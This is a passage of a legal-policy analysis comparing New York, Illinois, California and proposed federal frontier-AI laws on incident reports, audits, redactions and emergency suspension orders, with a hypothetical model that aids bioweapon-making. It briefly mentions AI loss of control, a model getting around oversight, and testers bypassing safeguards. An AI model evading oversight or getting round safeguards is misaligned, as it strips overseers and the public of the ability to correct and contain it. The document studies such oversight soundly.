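In California, a different schedule doesn't need the state's agreement. New York defines a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does, so an incident like the Hugging Face hack would raise the same dispute there. DIGIT must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public.

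Both the incident reports and the internal-use assessments are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. The exemption for the assessments mistakenly cites section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A requester could try to use this error to obtain the summaries, but a court would probably conclude that the legislature meant to protect them.

DIGIT may share these reports with other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes passing them between states securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then compare findings, but the public would still have no access. New York's exemption applies under its own records law, so a state receiving the reports would need its own protection against disclosure.

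#### What DIGIT publishes

DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. From January 1, 2028, it must also produce an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Act doesn't expressly require DIGIT to publish this report.

The annual report may also include "any information" that DIGIT considers relevant to frontier model safety, and the Act doesn't require anonymity for that part. DIGIT could apparently write that a named company's transparency report was not detailed enough, as long as it left out trade secrets and anything that would compromise security. An outsider could send DIGIT a critique to encourage this, though DIGIT would not have to reply.

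#### Regulations and findings

DIGIT may write regulations to implement the Act. It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including requiring developers to provide information after an incident and to send the office their frameworks. Large developers must publish their frameworks, but the Act itself doesn't require them to send DIGIT a copy, redacted or not.

This rulemaking power is much broader than the one California's Office of Emergency Services has under SB 53. New York's administrative procedure law generally lets the public comment on proposed regulations, so a biologist could ask DIGIT to require more detail about biological tests in every transparency report. Persuading DIGIT to require publication a month before release would be harder, because the Act expressly allows a developer to publish on the day it deploys the model.

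She would have no equivalent right to comment on one developer's finding. DIGIT doesn't approve frameworks, transparency reports or models, and doesn't have to issue a conclusion about them. It can also give some instructions without making a regulation. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that current guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries.

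Developers' frameworks may still get some outside review. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Hochul has launched a research center at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks companies submit. The RAISE Act gives the center no powers over developers and doesn't say whether the center must publish its reviews. If it published them, New Yorkers would have an expert opinion on each framework that didn't come from the company or its contractor.

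DIGIT has opened its registration portal. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's main penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It was the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

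The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* phases in its duties, so two news reports that give different starting dates are both partly right. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* says lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, while The Paypers gives the start of 2027.

| Duty | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
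| Published framework | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Transparency and incident reports | January 1, 2027 | No separate date |
| Independent audit | None | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later |
| State's first annual report | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

The duties without a separate date presumably begin when the Act takes effect. If so, in 2027 a large developer would have to summarize the assessments it carried out under its framework, even though Illinois wouldn't yet require it to have a framework. The developer would already need one for California and New York.

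#### What the auditor does

Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Auditors don't need a state license, whereas the FRONTIER Act in Congress would rely on federally licensed verifiers.

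The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, which sets the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, misleading statements and redactions. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

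This could make the auditor quite useful to the public, because an auditor who reads both the test results and the published summary can tell whether the summary is misleading or whether a redaction hides something merely embarrassing. SB 53 has no comparable routine check.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, though the audits mostly verify compliance. The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, describe material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend improvements, and assess internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If a developer's framework tolerates a high level of risk and the developer follows it faithfully, the audit could be entirely favorable.

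#### Who gets the report

The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

Officials therefore first see a redacted report, much as the public does. They can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it on the same grounds as under SB 53. A request could restore a few passages, because the initial copy has "appropriate redactions", a phrase that might allow more cuts than those grounds do. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the full audit report on request.

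As in California, the developer must describe and justify its redactions, but it also decides how much of the auditor's criticism of its earlier redactions to publish.

The Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession, and the auditor's notes and working papers, from Illinois's Freedom of Information Act. This suggests the drafters expected officials to obtain these documents occasionally, perhaps in an investigation. Incident reports, internal-use assessments and reports from protected employees are also exempt.

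Some of the protection for companies came late. Rewind 93.5 reported that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the audit's contents and proprietary information addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state emergency agency. Rules for on-site review are reasonable when the material could help someone make a weapon, but that doesn't explain why the Attorney General can't see the full report under similar conditions.

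#### Enforcement and comment

Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's main civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that never hires an auditor is liable. An unfavorable audit isn't itself a violation, but it may describe one, such as a failure to follow the framework.

As in New York, the emergency agency can impose a $1,000 daily penalty over a disclosure statement after giving the company notice and a hearing. Outsiders have no right to a hearing on an audit result or to a reply to a complaint about one.

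SB 315 also gives the public few general rules to comment on, because its operative sections have no rulemaking clause. If the federal government adopts equivalent incident-reporting standards, Illinois's emergency agency designates them on its website, whereas California's and New York's offices would adopt a regulation. Audits must follow general auditing standards and best practices, which the Act doesn't require any state body to write. If the emergency agency found authority outside the Act to issue binding rules, Illinois's ordinary rulemaking procedure should apply.

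### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California approached auditing from the other end. It set up a way to recognize competent auditors but didn't require developers to hire them.

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the Government Operations Agency designate AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing suitable methods. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency, by January 1, 2028, to develop application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO.

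The law does not require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still want an audit for legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under an identified standard relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The original bill offered developers much more. It would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final version is fairer to people who are harmed, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer.

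Lawmakers also narrowed what counts as an audit. An earlier version analyzed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection let an auditor either check compliance with state law or assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers only the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. IVOs still need expertise in assessing risk, so they may do broader work if a client asks.

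AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Earlier versions of SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the final version doesn't depend on it.

#### Comment on standards

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to gather stakeholders' views on standards, procedures and criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature and publish the criteria it adopts.

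The agency may consult consumer, labor and civil society groups "as appropriate", but they have no guaranteed seat. A working group also differs from notice and comment because the agency chooses who joins and SB 813 doesn't require it to answer objections from people who weren't invited.

The agency probably has to hold a formal public comment period, even though the enacted text doesn't mention regulations, which earlier versions of the bill expressly provided for. California's definition of a regulation covers standards of general application, and the agency will use the same criteria to accept or reject every applicant. The agency could argue that the criteria bind nobody because they are voluntary, but that argument seems weak because auditors who don't meet them will be refused.

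Comments on the criteria could matter outside California, because auditors seeking work in Illinois will have to demonstrate competence, and a California designation would be an obvious way to do it.

#### Comment on an auditor or an audit

SB 813 doesn't provide for public comment on an application to become an IVO. Admitting one auditor is an individual decision, so the rulemaking procedure wouldn't normally apply. The same is true of registering an auditor under AB 1405, unless that law gives outsiders a special role.

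Outsiders might have more influence over an IVO's removal. The agency's removal procedures must take into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's competence. Someone who found an error in a published audit could send the agency evidence, but SB 813 doesn't require the agency to set up a complaints process.

Audit results are even harder to obtain, because SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish them. Starting at least 12 months after its designation, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards, methods, governance and funding, but the report doesn't have to mention any model the IVO examined. The IVO may redact the report on much the same grounds that SB 53 gives developers.

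### When a private auditor reviews first

The public records law does not cover the files of a private auditor in Illinois, and the auditor owes its main contractual duties to the company it audits. If a state agency did the audits instead, people could request its files, and lawmakers could require the agency to take public comment before reaching a decision.

Agency review doesn't guarantee public disclosure. The Commerce Department office in S.5616 could have cleared a model without publishing anything. Illinois, by contrast, requires the developer to post a redacted report on its website within 30 days. An auditing firm may also find it easier than a state agency to hire people who understand frontier models, which partly answers Anthropic's complaint about SB 1047's regulator.

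The developer's power to choose the auditor is a bigger problem. SB 315 bars a developer from paying more for a favorable result, but the developer can still respond to an unfavorable result by hiring a different firm the following year. An auditor who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient. Published reports would help outsiders notice if a company changed auditors after criticism.

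An agency could also investigate a worrying model immediately, whereas the Illinois auditor reports on compliance annually, usually after people have been using the model for some time.

### The imaginary finding in New York and Illinois

In the earlier example, a developer's new model gives material help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Suppose the developer has more than $500 million in revenue, adds safeguards, judges them adequate and releases the model in New York in early 2028.

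DIGIT has the company's disclosure statement, which doesn't describe the model's dangers. It may also have a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. The outside biologist sees the transparency report on release day, with some of the biology removed. If she thinks the developer skipped the hard steps in its tests, she can write to the company, to DIGIT or to the Attorney General's new unit.

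Under the June 2025 text, she could have argued that the model still posed an unreasonable risk and that the developer had no right to release it. The Attorney General could have asked for the full protocol and gone to court. Under the amended Act, she has to show, using a redacted summary, that the developer broke its own framework or misled the public. She has a better opportunity if DIGIT proposes a regulation on what transparency reports must contain, because she can then ask for a list of the laboratory steps that every developer tested.

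In Illinois, the developer publishes the same transparency report, with the summaries in a machine-readable format. No auditor has to examine the model before release, so a model released just after the annual audit may be out for almost a year before the next one.

When the auditor arrives, they can read the test results that the biologist couldn't. If the framework promised a test of the hard steps and the developer never ran it, the auditor should report this as a material deviation and include the developer's explanation. The developer then has 30 days to redact and publish the report, and could remove the name of the missing test on public safety grounds, leaving a sentence about an incomplete biological evaluation.

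The biologist would still learn from that sentence that her suspicion was reasonable, and she could urge the Attorney General to investigate. But if the developer never promised the test in its framework, the auditor could find substantial compliance without considering whether the safeguards work. The Attorney General would receive the redacted report, and the biologist would have no right to question the auditor about it.

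## The FRONTIER Act of 2026: public rulemaking and confidential assessments

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bipartisan House bill that would create a federal regulator for frontier AI in the Department of Commerce and displace the main state laws on the subject. Anyone could comment on the regulator's general rules. Private auditors or, in an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce would make individual safety findings, and outsiders would have no right to take part.

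Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four other representatives on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. Some accounts confuse the bill with the draft. Crowell & Moring, for example, says Obernolte introduced his measure in June, when only the draft existed. The distinction matters here because the draft did not provide for emergency orders or require anyone to publish an auditor's report on a developer.

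### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by their and their affiliates' revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | What it publishes | What it sends to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report, by release day | Incident reports within 72 hours; unredacted copies of documents it redacts |
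| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Frontier AI framework; summary and redacted copy of an annual compliance audit | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; annual disclosure statement |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Summary and redacted copy of an IVO's assessment, at least every six months | Its response to each assessment |

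The spending test would cover some companies that California's law does not, such as one that spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned $100 million. But a developer has to meet both conditions. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no framework to publish and no IVO, even if it ran a very capable model in-house for years. It would still have to report incidents and could still receive an emergency order.

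The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive the reports and license the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill doesn't require Senate confirmation, which S.5616 would have required for the comparable official. Senators might therefore have no confirmation hearing at which to ask the nominee publicly what level of safety is sufficient.

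The bill defines critical safety incidents more broadly than California's SB 53 does. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count even if nobody gets hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the Hugging Face hack, which California officials decided was outside SB 53, would probably have qualified, and OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours. The public would have learned little from OpenAI's report, because the Under Secretary would include only anonymized and aggregated incident information in an annual report to Congress and the president, starting by January 1, 2028.

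As in California, members of the public could report incidents too, but the Under Secretary wouldn't have to review or answer their reports.

### Every regulation goes out for comment

Section 3(a) requires every regulation under the Act to follow section 553 of title 5, the federal notice-and-comment procedure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the Act's rulemaking authority "narrow", but it covers most of what an outside critic would want to influence.

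The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations on:

- minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, which the Under Secretary must review at least once a year;
- the licensing and oversight of IVOs, including conflicts of interest, minimum requirements for assessments, and the circumstances that make corrective action mandatory;
- criteria for when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties.

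The Under Secretary could also issue regulations, with no deadline, on:

- formats and procedures for reports and publications;
- procedures for redactions, including standards for justifying them;
- procedures for state attorneys general who choose to receive reports;
- higher thresholds for computation, revenue or spending;
- additional information that developers must put in incident reports and in their responses to assessments.

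SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework, so the first of these rules could have a real effect. The outside biologist in the earlier examples could ask that every framework be required to include tests of the hard steps in making a weapon. She could also propose that IVOs repeat some of a developer's tests, or that a developer name each test it ran even when it hides the result. If the Under Secretary agreed, these changes would affect every later finding.

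Section 553's exceptions would apply too. The Under Secretary might claim that the 180-day deadline was good cause for skipping public comment, though courts often find that a deadline alone isn't enough. The thresholds can only go up, as Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047, so commenters could oppose an increase but couldn't get smaller developers covered.

The bill leaves a more serious gap for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce may, but doesn't have to, publish "methods" for judging whether a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Section 3 doesn't list these methods among the regulations, so the department could call them guidance and issue them without a comment period, even though they would be the closest thing to a public standard for suspending a model.

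### The compliance audit and the IVO's assessment

The annual audit of large developers closely resembles the one in Illinois, with the same 30-day deadline for publishing a summary and a redacted report. The auditor needs no license and checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The developer also sends the redacted report to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorney general who has opted in.

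A licensed IVO has the harder job of assessing whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, an IVO might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a man-made epidemic. Technical evidence can inform that comparison but can't settle it, because the answer also depends on how much risk the public should bear for those benefits. The IVO, a private firm, would make this judgment, and the bill doesn't require it to consult anyone else.

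The IVO sends its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit the official copy first. The next steps run on short deadlines:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
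- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the key findings. By the same deadline, it publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

No state law yet requires anyone to publish an outside judgment on whether a named developer's safeguards are good enough, so this would be a gain for the public. But readers would get only the original report. If the IVO found a weakness, they might have to wait up to six months, until the next assessment, to learn whether the developer had fixed it.

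An IVO must also file a supplemental report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid. The publication duty doesn't cover these reports. That is hard to defend, because people may still be relying on the published assessment after the IVO has withdrawn its conclusion. If a supplemental report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, the developer could redact that description and publish the rest.

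None of this amounts to pre-deployment approval. The IVO doesn't have to examine a model before release, and the bill itself doesn't require a developer to follow the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations would determine when a developer must take corrective action. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check an IVO's findings or after a serious incident. It is unclear whether the developer would have to publish the result.

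### Redactions

One of the bill's two redaction clauses, in section 4(f), covers frameworks, transparency reports and compliance audits. It allows redactions on much the same grounds as SB 53, and also to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms".

The bill doesn't define that phrase. A developer could reasonably use it to withhold a detailed description of a safety filter from people who want to get around it. Read broadly, the phrase would let a developer hide how any of its safeguards work, and outside experts can't judge whether those safeguards are adequate without knowing something about them.

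Section 5(m) allows redactions to the public version of an IVO's assessment on grounds similar to those in section 4(f), and also for privacy. It allows them "only to the extent reasonably necessary", a limit that section 4(f) lacks. Both clauses require the developer to describe and justify the redactions in the published version.

Officials would see more than they do in California. A developer that redacts a document under section 4 must send the Under Secretary the full text without waiting for a request. It is unclear whether this applies to compliance audits, because a separate clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to redacted audit reports on request. A developer would presumably argue that the clause written specifically for audits prevails. The Under Secretary could try to settle this in the regulations on redactions.

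If a redaction in an IVO's assessment looks too broad, the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general can request a review. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was permissible, and may read the full report before deciding. Readers can't request a review themselves, but they could ask a sympathetic state attorney general from an opted-in state to request one. The Act has no such procedure for redactions in frameworks, transparency reports or compliance audits.

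### Records requests and state attorneys general

A requester couldn't use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the redacted parts of an IVO's assessment, because section 5(r) exempts "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials" that the Under Secretary receives under section 5. The clause cites section 552 as a whole instead of section 552(b)(3), the specific exemption that new secrecy laws are supposed to cite. A requester might challenge the exemption on that ground, but a court would probably enforce it because the instruction is so clear.

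The exemption doesn't cover section 4. The Under Secretary must restrict incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, but the bill doesn't exempt these records, or the unredacted copies of what developers publish, from public records requests. A reporter could therefore request an incident report, and the department would have to justify each deletion under FOIA's ordinary exemptions. Since *Argus Leader*, it could probably withhold much of the material as confidential business information. Even so, the federal bill would be slightly more open on this point than SB 53, which exempts every incident report from records requests.

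State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, internal-use summaries, IVO assessments, supplemental reports and referrals. They could also sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. It isn't clear whether they would get the full assessments, because one clause lets them receive the IVO's reports while another has the developer send them redacted copies. Only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General have an express right to the unredacted text.

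Section 5(r) refers only to federal FOIA, so a copy of a report held by a state office would come under that state's records law. State exemptions for trade secrets and investigative files would probably protect most of the report. The Under Secretary could also try to use the regulations on sending reports to the states to require more secrecy.

### Licensing the IVOs

To license an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its assessment plan is adequate. The developer chooses and pays its IVO, so the IVO has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Illinois. But the revocation rules also give it a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended a sufficient fix, and can show that the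 developer failed to make it.

The threat of losing the license matters because the bill protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person could sue only over death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

The bill provides no public comment on licensing decisions, each of which concerns a single applicant. But the regulations would set up expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise the Under Secretary on issuing and revoking licenses. If a panel includes people from outside government, it may come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires open meetings and lets members of the public submit written statements. The panel could still close a meeting to discuss trade secrets or classified information.

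These panels probably give outsiders their best chance under the bill to comment on an individual decision. The biologist could serve on one, or write to one and argue that an applicant's biological tests were too easy. But the decision would be about an auditor, not a model, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the applicant's plan.

### Emergency orders

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce may order a model suspended or restricted if its development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending". Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, and willful violators could face up to 10 years in prison.

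#### The finding, and the chance to cure

A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, the department must also prepare a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

Because that work takes time, the Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to be heard and fix the problem before the order is issued. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and, promptly after serving the order, give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

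A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can't issue a second one against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once its stated conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed. If the developer asks the Secretary to lift an order, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

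#### The developer's hearing

The developer can apply for an expedited hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the application. The Secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.

These protections are useful, but the Secretary who issued the order also rules on the challenge, even if a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary conducts the hearing. The bill doesn't require a decision based on a formal record, so the process is probably not formal adjudication, and the developer might not be able to cross-examine the government's experts.

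Only the parties have a right to speak at this hearing. The bill has no provision for anyone else to join, attend or submit evidence, though the Secretary could probably choose to hear from an outside expert, and either side might want one as a witness.

#### Courts, Congress and publication

A developer generally can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless its claim is constitutional. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. then has exclusive jurisdiction. The court may set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit.

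The bill doesn't limit these lawsuits to developers, so a customer who depended on a suspended model could conceivably sue. As under S.5616, someone suing because the Secretary didn't suspend a model would have a much weaker case, since the Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to.

Four congressional committees receive each order within three days, in unclassified form as far as practicable, and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals, and decisions to lift an order, and must describe and justify any redactions, but the bill sets no deadline for publication. It does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, hearing results, or refusals to lift an order.

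Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, reported that Trahan criticized existing federal governance of AI as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" when she urged the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill. The exclusivity clause addresses the "ad hoc" complaint well but helps less with the "opaque" one, since an emergency can begin and end without a published order.

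### An order from March to July 2028

Suppose Congress had passed the July text at the end of 2026 and the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO in mid-2027. Very large developers wouldn't need an IVO until mid-2028, but the developer in the biological-weapons example hires one early. On January 15, 2028, the IVO's regular assessment finds the developer's safeguards acceptable. The new model gives material help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but the developer judges its safeguards adequate and releases the model on February 1.

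Late in February, the IVO's testers find a reliable way around the safeguards. On March 1, the IVO determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Because its January finding no longer holds, it also has seven days to file a supplemental report.

The Secretary gets the referral on March 4 and serves a provisional order on March 5 that suspends access to the model. One day leaves little time to give the developer notice and a chance to cure, so the Secretary states in writing that the danger was too urgent to delay the order. The developer applies for a hearing on March 15, the last day it can. The Secretary upholds the order on April 14 and issues a final order on April 19.

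| Date in 2028 | What happens | Who gets the documents | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Developer releases the model | Under Secretary gets the full transparency report | Redacted transparency report |
| March 1 | IVO determines that the risk is imminent | No filing due yet | Nothing |
| By March 4 | IVO refers the matter | Secretary, and perhaps opted-in state attorneys general | Nothing |
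| March 5 | Secretary serves the provisional order | Developer | No required publication |
| By March 8 | Secretary notifies Congress; IVO files its supplemental report | Four committees get the order; Under Secretary, developer and opted-in state attorneys general get the report | No required publication |
| March 15 to April 14 | Developer contests the order | Developer gets the information behind it | No required publication |
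| April 19 | Provisional order ends; Secretary issues the final order | Developer, and the committees by April 22 | Final order, possibly redacted |
| July 18 | Final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it | Committees get notice of a lapse by July 25 | A renewal, if there is one |

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect, and a provisional order lapses on the 45th day after service. If that day is April 19, a cautious Secretary would issue the final order on April 18 to avoid a dispute over whether the provisional order had already lapsed.

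The developer can also shorten the timetable by applying for a hearing. If it applied on March 6 and the Secretary ruled on April 5, the provisional order would lapse on April 12, seven days after the ruling, unless a final order replaced it sooner.

The biologist would probably hear in early March that the model had gone offline, because its customers would notice. The developer could explain why, since the bill doesn't forbid it from discussing the order. If the order had covered only internal use, she might have heard nothing. She may know whether the developer's proposed fix would stop a trained person, which would be useful at the hearing, but she has no right to attend. She could write to the Secretary, or to the committees that have had the order since March 8. A committee could hold its own public hearing and invite her, though the bill doesn't require one.

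The first official document she can count on is the final order, which comes after the Secretary has decided. If the Secretary gave notice on March 4 and the developer repaired the safeguards that night, there would be no order to publish or send to Congress, even though the IVO had found an imminent risk of mass casualties. The IVO's next regular assessment, due by July 15, might describe the episode, and the developer would have until mid-August to publish a redacted copy.

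### What changed from the June draft

Before introducing a bill, the sponsors invited feedback on the June draft from stakeholders, experts and the public (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In a statement the same day, they said the draft "isn't a final product" (quoted in Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) said the July bill incorporated a lot of the feedback (statement reproduced by Capitol Releases).

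The draft gave oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) differs from the July bill in several ways that affect the public.

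| Subject | June 4 draft | July 23 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need an IVO | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Very large developers only |
| Individual IVO reports | Confidential, with published summaries of aggregate findings | Developer publishes a redacted copy |
| "Risk-prevention mechanisms" as a ground for redaction | No | Yes |
| IVO finds an imminent risk | Refers a developer's violation to attorneys general within seven days | Refers the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours |
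| Emergency orders | None | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Included | None |
| Expiry | Frontier AI duties and preemption end after three years unless Congress renews them | None |

The change in the second row matters most to outsiders. Under the draft, an IVO could have found a named company's safeguards inadequate without anyone having to publish that finding. The July bill makes those reports public but requires them from fewer companies. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue would have needed an IVO under the draft but would need only the compliance audit under the bill, assuming it spent enough on AI.

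The bill also omits the draft's requirement that a framework explain how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Under Secretary could perhaps restore that requirement through the regulations on minimum requirements, and commenters would have good reason to ask for it.

### State laws and the November rework

Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could keep laws of general application, rules on how people use AI, protections for minors, and rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause is aimed at, although a state might argue that SB 53 imposes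 nothing "new" because it is already in force.

The clause would apply on enactment, but the federal framework and audit duties wouldn't start for a year, and the IVO duty would start later still. During that first year, a developer could take down the framework it publishes for California without breaking an enforceable law. AVERI asked the sponsors to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready, which seems clearly right.

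Section 9 would probably also stop a state from opening individual findings to the public itself. A state would need a developer's risk assessment to hold a public hearing on it, and a law requiring the developer to hand it over would be the kind of disclosure obligation the bill displaces.

That could change in the next version. In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) similarly reports that more protective state laws would stand under her section-by-section summary of November 19. A state could then try to add a comment period before release, although a developer might dispute in court whether a right to comment makes a law more protective.

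The rework would also require developers to report more about safety incidents. A company that lets its AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, would face new disclosure and audit duties. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Neither account mentions public comment on an individual finding.

The July bill has made little visible progress. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed it still pending in committee in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said the package could be ready for a floor vote in December. It is unclear whether the hearing took place. Lau and colleagues' November entry on the bill describes the rewrite but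 mentions no hearing.

The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then. If Democrats hold majorities in the next Congress, Trahan's version would probably have the better chance of a hearing.

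## Other federal proposals from June to December 2026

About seven weeks before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the Trump administration began reviewing and restricting individual frontier models without a new statute. Other members of Congress, and Anthropic, have since proposed their own procedures for stopping a dangerous model. One would leave the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and another to a federal judge.

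### The June order and the export controls

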